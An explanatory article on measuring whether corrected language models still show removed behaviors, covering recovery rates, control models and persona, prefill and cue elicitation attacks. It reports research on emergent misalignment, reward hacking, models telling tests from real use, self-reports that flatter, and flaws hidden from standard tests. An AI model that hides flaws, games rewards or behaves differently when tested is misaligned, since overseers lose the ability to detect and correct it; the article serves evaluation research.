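# Measuring whether a corrected AI model's old behavior can still be brought out: attack strength, control models and elicitation curves

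## What a recovery rate is and why one number is not enough

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good replies. Either stage can leave the model with unwanted behavior, such as flattering users, writing code with security holes, or giving dangerous advice. When developers notice such a flaw, they usually train the model further to remove it.

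A correction is further training meant to remove a known unwanted behavior, called the pre-correction behavior, from a model. The uncorrected model is the model just before this training, and the corrected model is the same model afterwards. After a correction, developers need to know whether the model's dispositions changed (what it would do across all the inputs it might receive) or only its replies to the inputs they tried.

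Much of the research on this uses a flaw called emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The trained model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of those answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

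A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods on it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Testers know what flaw a model organism has, but they almost never know this about a model in ordinary use.

### Asking the model

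The easiest way to check a correction is to ask the corrected model about itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models broadly harmful, and then corrected them by training on the same questions with right answers. At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Both scales run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful.

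| Model | Measured harmfulness, before and after correction | Self-rated harmfulness, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

A developer relying on the self-ratings would have reached roughly the right conclusion about the full-size model but been badly misled about nano, whose self-rated harmfulness fell by almost three quarters while its measured harmfulness fell by less than a fifth. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt and could stay high even if the model's typical reply had improved a lot. But nano scored 0.07 under the same rule before any of this training, so the corrected version was still much more harmful than the original. Vaugrante and colleagues consider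 self-ratings a useful signal because the ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness across fifteen model versions (a rank correlation of 0.79), but they warn against treating self-ratings as sufficient for oversight.

Results are worse for questions about particular situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own rates of behaviors such as dropping a correct answer when a user pushes back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to what they did (a correlation of +0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behavior just as well, at +0.28. Asking models about themselves added only a flattering bias, as their self-predictions for harmful behaviors were 0.15 lower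 than their predictions for a generic agent.

These findings are compatible because Vaugrante and colleagues compared very different versions of a model, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within a single model. A developer who has just corrected a flaw mostly needs to know how the model differs between situations, because a flaw that survives is likely to survive only in some of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for personality-like traits. In a comparison of nine models, human ratings were unrelated or inversely related to the models' self-descriptions on every trait except verbosity.

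Training can also change a model's self-description without removing the behavior. At first, the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built often admitted their implanted behavior when asked. The researchers then trained them on edited transcripts with the admissions removed. Admissions became much rarer, yet every model still showed its implanted behavior more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B they were all built from. The researchers suppressed the admissions deliberately, but a correction whose training data contain many assurances of good conduct might have the same effect by accident.

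### What a clean test leaves open

Observing behavior is better than asking about it, but a standard test covers only the situations its designers included. This limit can matter a great deal, as in a case that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in November 2025. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means earning reward in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model toward replies people prefer.

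*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, depending on the test. In agentic tests, the model works through a task in many steps instead of answering a question. MacDiarmid and colleagues named this pattern context-dependent misalignment. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have reported a complete success. Testing the model in a setting unlike the one used in its safety training was enough to find the problem, without any trickery. In their own experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap after several common corrections when prompts contained cues from the flawed training data.

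A clean result may also mislead because the model can distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had twelve models classify them. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

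Models show this ability when asked to, but it is much less clear whether they use it unprompted and behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehavior but also made the models more aware of their situation, so test recognition may account for part of the improvement. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models remark that they are being tested, it has little effect on their behavior. The evidence justifies some suspicion of a clean test, but not the assumption that a model that passes is behaving well only because it recognized the test.

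### Provoking the behavior

Neither a model's description of itself nor a standard test is enough to tell whether the old behavior remains, so testers try to bring it out. An elicitation attack is any input chosen to make a model show a behavior it does not show by default. The word "attack" comes from computer security, but the behavior need not be dangerous. For example, researchers have used a habit of writing in capital letters.

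Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in all capitals. A model trained on these answers picks up both habits. The researchers then put the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." in front of every training example. When they removed it after training, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitalized replies. This technique, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the behavior shows less when the instruction is absent. It stops a habit from spreading instead of removing an established one, but it raises the same doubt about whether the behavior can still be brought out. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still brought out broad misalignment in models inoculated against it.

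Suppose a developer has trained the capitals out of a model. A tester can try to bring them back in three common ways.

*Persona induction* gives the model a character or role. For example, the tester might tell it to answer as a telegraph operator from 1910, whose messages all went out in capitals. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. It studied the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, and concluded that training steers a model toward its assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. A correction that mostly affected the assistant's manner could therefore leave other characters unchanged.

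A *contextual cue* is a feature of the input that resembles the material the model learned the habit from. In this example, the tester could set a short mathematics problem that doesn't mention capitals.

A *prefill* is text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If the prefill is "THE ANSWER IS", the model must either continue in capitals or change style mid-sentence.

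A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, must then decide whether each response shows the behavior. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used two kinds of judge. For capitals, they wrote a rule that counts a response if it has at least five alphabetic tokens (words or pieces of words) and at least 80% of them are in upper case. No such rule exists for misalignment, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 score every response for alignment and coherence, and counted those that were coherent but badly aligned.

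With a judge in place the tester can compute a recovery rate, the share of test items on which an attack brings out the pre-correction behavior within a stated budget:

recovery rate = (items on which the attack brings out the behavior within the budget) ÷ (all items tested)

The budget here is the attack budget, meaning the resources the attack may use, such as the number of attempts at each item.

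The rate can depend heavily on the attack. Kwon and colleagues inoculated a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, against emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no standing instruction and 48.1% of the time with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. Because that instruction asks for malice outright, a model with no such training might well comply to some extent, so the second figure alone doesn't prove that the flaw was there all along. Kwon and colleagues therefore also ran the original Qwen model under the same instructions.

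### Two results, four readings

Two invented results show the difficulty. In both, a tester puts 100 questions to the model whose developer has trained away the capitals.

Suppose first that the tester prefills every reply with a few capitalized words, and 40 of the 100 replies continue in capitals, a recovery rate of 40%. The habit may have survived the correction, or the capitalized opening may lead even a model that never had the habit to continue in capitals. To find out, the tester can run the same attack on a never-trained model, a comparable model that never saw the data that produced the behavior. If that model continues in capitals on 38 questions, the attack alone accounts for nearly all of the 40%. If it does so on only one, the habit very probably survived. The never-trained model's rate under the same attack and budget is the background rate. Sheshadri and colleagues plotted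 a similar baseline for their model organisms, the rate at which the untrained Llama model showed each behavior.

Even when the background rate is known, 40% could be a good or a poor result for the developer, depending on how the uncorrected model responds to the same attack. If that model continues in capitals on all 100 questions, the correction achieved a good deal, but if it does so on only 42, the correction achieved almost nothing.

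Now suppose the tester assigns a single persona, asks each question once, and gets no capitals. The recovery rate is 0%, but the habit may be gone or the attack may have been too weak to bring it out. If the habit turns up in only one reply out of 200, a test with one attempt at each of 100 questions will miss it about 60% of the time. The persona may also have been a bad choice. If the tester picked a poet who shuns capital letters, the uncorrected model might have scored 0% too, and more attempts with that persona would not have helped.

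A recovery rate alone, whether 40% or 0%, therefore leaves out four facts: the attack budget, the background rate, the uncorrected model's rate under the same attack, and the quality of the search that produced the attack.

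## Control models and what each one rules out

A recovery rate alone leaves out, among other things, the background rate and the uncorrected model's rate. Testers measure these two rates by running the same attack on other models, which serve as controls. Each control differs from the corrected model in a known part of its training, so when the results differ, the tester knows where to look for the cause.

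### Four models from two choices

A corrected model has had training that produced the flaw and training meant to remove it. Leaving out one or both gives three more models, for a set of four.

| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the behavior | Never-trained model | Correction-only model |
| Trained on the behavior | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |

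The model never trained on the behavior shows whether the attack alone could explain a result, and the uncorrected model shows whether the attack can bring out the behavior at all. Sometimes an attack gives similar results in both. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), ten persona and prefill attacks brought out hidden behaviors at indistinguishable rates in flawed models and their matched controls.

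The correction-only model receives the correction but was never trained to show the behavior being corrected. It is useful because a correction can change how a model responds to an attack even when there is no old behavior to remove. Researchers rarely build one, perhaps because it has nothing to correct.

Suppose a developer trains a model out of writing in capitals with a thousand replies in ordinary type, and a tester then starts each reply with a few capitalized words. The never-trained model continues in capitals on 38 of 100 questions and the corrected model on only 20, even though the never-trained model never had the habit. But a thousand replies in ordinary type might teach any model to drop capitals quickly. If the correction-only model, which was trained on the same replies but never had the habit, continues in capitals on just 5 questions, the 15 additional cases in the corrected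 model are probably left over from the habit. If the correction-only model also scores 20, this attack gives no evidence that the habit survived.

### Normalized recovery

Raw rates are hard to compare across attacks and models because the background rate changes each time. Normalized recovery, written R, puts the corrected model's rate on a scale where the never-trained model is 0 and the uncorrected model is 1:

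R = (corrected − never-trained) ÷ (uncorrected − never-trained)

All three rates must come from the same attack, test items, budget and judge. An R of 0.4 means that, under this attack, two fifths of the increase caused by the flawed training remains.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates needed to calculate it. The researchers taught two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice exam questions. In 80% of the 2,000 training examples, the question included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a professor had confirmed it, and the training answer followed the cue. The researchers then tried several corrections. One was fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on 1,000 other cued questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.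 Another was gradient-ascent unlearning, which runs training in reverse on the cheating answers to make them less likely, while training normally on questions without cues.

Their exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted wrong option when a cue appears, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. The cue therefore serves as the attack.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | R | Accuracy with cue | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | R | Accuracy with cue |
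|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 26.1% | 0 | 43.0% | 19.8% | 0 | 42.9% |
| Uncorrected | 70.3% | 1 | 14.0% | 71.9% | 1 | 9.7% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning | 5.9% | −0.46 | 51.1% | 3.9% | −0.31 | 45.6% |
| Corrected by gradient ascent | 44.7% | 0.42 | 31.8% | 0.6% | −0.37 | 0.7% |

For GPT-OSS-20B after gradient ascent, R is (44.7 − 26.1) ÷ (70.3 − 26.1), or 0.42. The raw rate of 44.7% makes the correction look worse than it was, because the original model already followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time.

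After fine-tuning, R is (5.9 − 26.1) ÷ (70.3 − 26.1), or −0.46. It is negative because this correction moved the model below its starting point of 26.1. The correction taught the model to ignore hints, which the original model did poorly, and accuracy on cued questions also rose above the original's.

These results don't show whether any of the cheating habit remained, because He et al. began every correction of this flaw from the flawed model and so had no correction-only model to compare with. The corrected model's 5.9% would contain a trace of the old habit if the original GPT-OSS-20B had dropped to 1% after the same 1,000 examples, but not if it had dropped to 6%.

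The same gap makes a later result hard to interpret. The fine-tuned model's exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating. The old habit may be returning, or the model may be drifting back toward the original model's ordinary rate of 26.1%. Giving a correction-only model the same extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

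### When normalized recovery misleads

The denominator of R is the gap between the never-trained and uncorrected models' scores, so R becomes unstable when that gap is small. If those models score 2% and 5%, a corrected model that scores 4% has an R of 0.67. On a 100-item test, a difference of one item would lower the corrected model's score to 3% and halve its R to 0.33.

Even when the gap between the two reference rates is wide, errors in those rates carry over into R. He and colleagues reported a second exploit rate for the original GPT-OSS-20B, 32.6%, in a later comparison with the same questions and setup. Using that figure instead of 26.1% moves R for fine-tuning from −0.46 to −0.71, and for gradient ascent from 0.42 to 0.32. The two corrections keep their order because the gap is about 40 points. If the gap were only 5 points, the same 6.5-point shift would make R meaningless. Testers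 should therefore report the three raw rates beside R, and omit R when they cannot clearly tell the never-trained and uncorrected models apart.

Very strong attacks cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. If the never-trained model scores 96%, the uncorrected model 100% and the corrected model 99%, R is 0.75, but the uncorrected and never-trained models differ by only four items in a hundred. Such attacks can also hide a real improvement. If both the uncorrected and the corrected model score 100%, R is 1, even if the correction would have halved the rate under a milder attack.

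R can also exceed 1. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, against about 1.5% for the original model. After one version of gradient ascent, the rate was 32.1%, which gives an R of 1.09. Given the variation between training runs, this is best read as no improvement.

Negative values are the easiest to misread because they look like an especially thorough correction. They may depend on the test material. *UNO* (2025), a paper on making image generators forget a category of pictures, offers a parallel. It compared "unlearned" models with a reference model retrained for the purpose, after briefly training each on examples of the forgotten category. Every unlearned model produced less of the category than the reference on a set of handwritten digits, but more on a set of celebrity faces.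 Each figure came from a single run, but the reversal is a reason not to generalize from one negative value. A negative value can also mean that the correction damaged the model.

### Damage that passes for success

The Qwen3-4B columns in the table contain an example. Gradient ascent reduced the exploit rate to 0.6%, the lowest of the six corrections that He and colleagues tried. Its R of −0.37 is also lower than the −0.31 for fine-tuning. But the model answered only 0.7% of cued questions correctly, so it had almost stopped choosing the right answer as well as the planted one. The researchers remark that gradient ascent broke the coherence of the responses, which would lower the exploit rate too.

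Every comparison of recovery rates therefore needs a capability check that includes the attacked inputs. Without cues, the same damaged model still answered 39.5% of questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for the original. A developer who looked only at accuracy without cues would have seen a substantial loss but missed the collapse on inputs with cues.

Damage to a model can also reduce the number of questions used to calculate its exploit rate. One correction that used only reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy without cues to 25.1%. The exploit rate counts only questions that the model gets right without a cue, so the reported rate of 74.8% is based on about 50 of the 200 test questions.

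Testers can't count right answers when the behavior is open-ended, but they can score coherence. They usually count only coherent answers as misaligned, which keeps gibberish out of the total but also gives a low misalignment rate to a model that produces mostly gibberish. They should therefore report the share of coherent answers under attack next to the recovery rate for every model they compare.

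### A weak remnant and an unclean control

Dubiński and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on the controls. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on the insecure-code dataset, then corrected it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign examples, which were ordinary user requests with helpful answers. They tested it on the eight open-ended questions common in this research, sampling 100 answers per question from each of three training runs.

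After 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. The researchers then added a standing instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code. The instruction contained no harmful request, but it resembled the flawed training data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, while the untouched GPT-4o stayed at 0% under the same instruction.

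That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and in the run examined in detail, the problem was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Even this small number deserves attention because the control indicates that the template alone does not produce misaligned answers. By comparison, GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% benign examples gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same instruction. If the uncorrected model was at least that bad, R is below 0.02. The correction removed nearly all of the behavior under this attack, and a standard test would have missed the rest.

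The researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, where some misalignment survived about 43,000 benign examples. They also saw it with benign examples from a different dataset. The mixing experiment included models trained only on benign examples, which amount to correction-only models, but the researchers compared the 0.41% figure with the untouched GPT-4o. This probably matters little here, since helpful chat answers seem unlikely to teach a model to become harmful when it sees a template.

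Prompts can also serve as controls. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. They asked it pairs of questions that differed only in setting. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to a user bored on a road trip.

Another of their results concerns a control that earlier work had treated as clean. In the original research on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with two controls. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with user requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered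 more than the code itself.

Dubiński and colleagues asked these models the test questions again, this time with a classroom framing like the one in the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o models trained on the educational version gave them only 0.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the model.

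A tester who used the educational GPT-4.1 as the never-trained model would have measured a background rate of 7.1% under this framing and subtracted a real flaw from the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes more generally that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor". The secure-code model is the safer choice because it never saw the harmful answers in any framing.

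### Controls for inoculated models

Inoculation prompting intervenes during the flawed training instead of after it, but the same comparisons apply. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the same instruction to be a malicious assistant before every example. They then tested these models with no instruction and with seven different instructions, and ran the same tests on the original GPT-4.1 and on models trained on secure code.

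Some of the instructions were innocent, such as one to seek the truth and another to speak bluntly without worrying about causing offense. These brought out misaligned answers in the inoculated models but not in either control, with especially high rates for the blunt instruction. This is much stronger evidence than misaligned answers given in compliance with the malicious instruction. The only control missing from the sweep was the equivalent of a correction-only model, which would have been trained on secure code preceded by the malicious instruction.

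A further experiment shows that a corrected model can produce the old behavior more often than the uncorrected model, which therefore does not always mark the top of the scale. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 individually harmless questions and answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for their name in the distinctive answer format of those 90 examples, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with an instruction about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay largely prevented this. But when the test included that same instruction, the inoculated models named Hitler in nearly all their answers, while models trained without inoculation never did.

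The untouched GPT-4.1 probably also scored zero, in which case the denominator of R is zero and R is undefined. R makes sense only if the intervention leaves behind some fraction of an old behavior. Here the intervention tied the behavior to a new trigger, which can be seen only in the raw rates of the separate models.

For a later experiment, the researchers planned to inoculate models against giving false answers to trivia questions. Before training, they confirmed that the attack, which was the inoculation instruction itself, brought out about 0% misalignment in the models. After training, it brought out 11.6% in a GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers and 21.6% in one trained on another model's. Because of the earlier check, they could attribute both figures to the training.

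### Building a matched control

The original model is the easiest control to obtain among those never trained on the harmful answers. But it also had no further training of any kind, and fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model. A matched control should therefore have the same amount of training as the flawed model, on similar material without the flaw.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of control. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the original GPT-4o scored 75.5%, a version trained on secure code (the matched control) 83.0%, and a version trained on insecure code 63.5%. The insecure-code version scored 12.0 points below the original and 19.5 below the matched control. The original is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether the product got worse, while the matched control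 isolates the effect of the insecure code.

The difference can be much larger under attack. The same researchers stopped the insecure-code training early to try to prevent emergent misalignment, then tried to bring the misalignment out with hostile standing instructions. Early stopping prevents a flaw instead of correcting it, but R works the same way with the early-stopped model in place of the corrected one.

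| Model and attack | Trained on secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained on insecure code | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to be evil | 36% | 45% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B, three hostile instructions | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% | about 0.75 |

The early-stopped models have nearly the same raw rate, but most of DeepSeek-V3.1's rate is background. Under instructions that mentioned writing code, its secure-code control reached 60–64%, compared with 36–45% for the early-stopped version. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the control in Tan and colleagues' work on inoculation stayed near zero under such prompts. A tester who assumed that DeepSeek-V3.1's control would do the same would have mistaken general fragility after fine-tuning for a hidden flaw.

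To build a matched control, the developer writes two answers to every training prompt, one with the flaw and one without, and trains a copy of the same starting model on each set of answers with the same settings. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) generated 4,100 training prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer, for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization).

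Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the task of the flawed data than to prompts that shared its topic. If a flaw came from bad medical advice, requests for financial advice may therefore reveal more than requests to summarize medical texts. They also found that aligned data from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of test prompts. Since so many corrections achieve this, a near-zero score without an attack does little to distinguish a thorough correction from a shallow one.

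The two sets of answers must also match in format, including length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples initially appeared to realign the model and keep it aligned through the second round of risky training.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, they could misalign the corrected model again. The correction had seemed permanent largely because of this difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. The main experiments used a single model, though the researchers report similar trends with medical advice.

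Format also matters in research on removing knowledge from models. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that how much "forgotten" knowledge retraining recovers depends heavily on whether the retraining data have the same format as the data used for unlearning. It also warns that fine-tuning a model that never saw the material, even on other data, may introduce some of the knowledge the tester is looking for. Unless the tester also fine-tunes a model never trained on the material in the same way, this newly introduced knowledge would look like recovered knowledge.

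### Showing that the flaw was there

A test of a correction also requires that the uncorrected model had the flaw, which training on bad data does not guarantee. Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) and trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They had each version complete 240 unfinished sentences three times, and counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one.

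Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs. Three others met it in one of the two runs, which is one reason to train more than one copy. The other seven did not meet it in either run. If a tester had trained one of these seven on insecure code, applied a correction and then failed to bring out any misalignment, the result would not have shown whether the correction worked.

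Another team's experiment cannot safely replace a check for the flaw in one's own model, even when both teams start from the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B, where the version trained on insecure code scored no worse than the version trained on secure code. He et al. measured 29.5% misaligned answers in the same model after training it on insecure code. The teams used different questions, judges and training settings, and He et al. compared the result with the original model instead of a secure-code version. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. He et al. checked for the flaw in each of their own models and dropped Qwen3-4B from this experiment because the effect was too weak.

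The check should cover the attack as well as the plain test questions. The models that took on Hitler's persona without inoculation clearly had the flaw, but they scored zero under one instruction, so a corrected model's zero under that instruction would not have shown that the correction worked.

### When the controls do not exist

Developers of production models can rarely train a second model from scratch as a control, but they often have checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The checkpoint saved just before the correction is the uncorrected model. MacDiarmid and colleagues got their figure of up to 70% on agentic tests by comparing against such a checkpoint. That figure is a percentage of the rate before safety training, so it equals R only if a never-trained model would have scored zero on the same tests.

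A checkpoint from before the flawed data entered training can stand in for the never-trained model, if the developer knows when the data entered. The older the checkpoint, the more it differs from the corrected model in other ways, including general ability. With such a checkpoint, a correction-only model may take little extra training, because corrections tend to be short. The fine-tuning correction in the cheating experiment used only 1,000 examples.

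Outside testers usually can't access checkpoints, so they may have to estimate the background rate from other models. That estimate can be far off because rates can differ widely between models. Under an instruction that mentioned insecure code, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers at least 60% of the time, while the secure-code version of Qwen3-235B did so at most 27% of the time. Several comparison models are better than one, and testers should report the range of rates instead of the average.

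A tester who has only the corrected model can still try the same kind of attack with an unrelated behavior. Suppose the tester starts the model's replies in capitals, and the model continues in capitals on 40 of 100 questions. The tester can then start the replies in another odd style that the model is unlikely to have learned as a habit, such as putting a hyphen between every two words. If the model also continues the hyphens on 40 questions, it is probably copying whatever opening it gets. If it continues them on only two, the capitals may be a surviving habit, or they may be easier to continue because ordinary writing contains far more capitals than hyphens. Trying several unrelated styles, including some that are common in ordinary writing, makes the second explanation easier to rule out.

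## How persona and prefill attacks vary in strength

Comparing a corrected model with its controls shows what one attack brings out at one strength. But testers can make a persona, a contextual cue or a prefill milder or stronger, and a model that resists one version may show its old behavior under another. It therefore helps to record the attack's strength with every result.

### From a neutral prompt to a direct request

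Persona and cue attacks range from instructions unrelated to the behavior to instructions that request it outright. Kwon and colleagues tested models inoculated against emergent misalignment with 18 standing instructions and models inoculated against capitals with 20. The instructions fall into a rough order, though Kwon and colleagues did not rank them.

| Setting | Misalignment | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
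| Neutral | Answer as yourself | Answer normally |
| Contextual cue | Give advice; act as an accountant or a lawyer | Write like a town crier or an emergency alert |
| Direct request | Give bad advice; be a malicious assistant | Always capitalize |

The misalignment cues resemble the training data, which consisted of bad advice on medicine, finance, law, security and extreme sports. The cues for capitals evoke kinds of writing that people associate with capitals.

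A successful attack means something different at each setting. If the old behavior appears under a neutral prompt, the correction has failed. If it appears under a contextual cue, and a model never trained to show it does not do so under the same cue, some of the old habit has probably survived, because nothing in the prompt asked for it. Results from a direct request are harder to interpret. Almost any capable model will write in capitals when told to, so a corrected model that does so may only be following instructions. Most developers would want it to, and a correction that left it unable to do so would have created a new flaw.

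Kwon and colleagues found that misaligned answers rose from 1.2% with no instruction to 48.1% with the malicious one, which is at the top of this scale. Both figures are averages over five inoculated copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one for each kind of bad advice. The malicious instruction was the exact sentence that preceded every example in the inoculation training, so the 48.1% could reflect a trigger learned in training as well as plain obedience. The original Qwen's rate with the same instruction is the control for obedience, and testing a paraphrase would show how much depends on the exact wording.

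Kwon and colleagues plotted the original and inoculated models' rates side by side for some of the instructions, but did not state the original model's rates in the text. The gap between the two bars for each instruction is the useful measure, and the highest bar may not have the largest gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the malicious instruction brings out misalignment in 45% of the original model's answers and 48% of the inoculated model's, while a milder instruction gives 0% and 10%. The milder instruction is better evidence of a surviving flaw. A possible example from the actual experiment is an instruction to enjoy giving unusual tips, which contains no request for harm but still raised the inoculated models' rate.

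### Measuring strength inside the model

This order is based on the content of the instructions, which doesn't reliably predict how strongly they affect a particular model. Kwon and colleagues cite a case from Tan and colleagues' work in which a benign-sounding instruction to write secure code brought out misalignment in a model inoculated with the malicious instruction, even though the two instructions share almost no words.

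Kwon and colleagues looked for a better guide in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer of the network. For each instruction, they recorded the hidden state at the last point before the reply began and measured how similar it was to the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples. They then checked whether the instructions with the most similar states also produced the most misalignment. For comparison, they used a separate program to score how close each instruction was in meaning to the inoculation instruction.

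| Behavior and model | Rank correlation with hidden-state similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did so badly on capitals because an instruction to avoid upper case has much the same subject as one that demands it. The hidden-state figures may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for capitals. The results are correlational, so they don't show that the hidden state causes the behavior to return, and they come from a single model family.

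Even a correlation is useful for choosing attacks, because a tester with access to the model's internals could use it to rank hundreds of candidate instructions without generating or judging any replies, then test only the most promising. For an ordinary correction, the natural reference point would be the average hidden state on the flawed training data, but Kwon and colleagues tested only inoculated models.

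For personas, testers also need to know how far an assigned character has moved the model from its usual one. Lu and colleagues measure this with the Assistant Axis. For each of 275 roles, they wrote five instructions and asked the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the model's internal activity over the replies in which it played the role, and separately over replies in its ordinary assistant character. The axis is the difference between the assistant average and the average of all the fully played roles. A reply's position along the axis shows how assistant-like the model's internal state was while producing it. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant end, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie near the other.

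Lu and colleagues also shifted the models' internal activity away from the assistant end of the axis, which made the models more willing to take on other identities. Larger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Activity along the axis therefore affects behavior. Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it.

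A tester can use the axis to check whether a persona attack changed the model's persona. If a pirate persona moves the never-trained model far along the axis but barely moves the corrected model, a low recovery rate may mean only that the corrected model has become less likely to adopt that persona. However, distance from the assistant does not measure harm. A ghost persona is far from the assistant but may be kind. A crooked financial adviser may be a better test of a model trained on bad financial advice, even though that persona may be close to the assistant.

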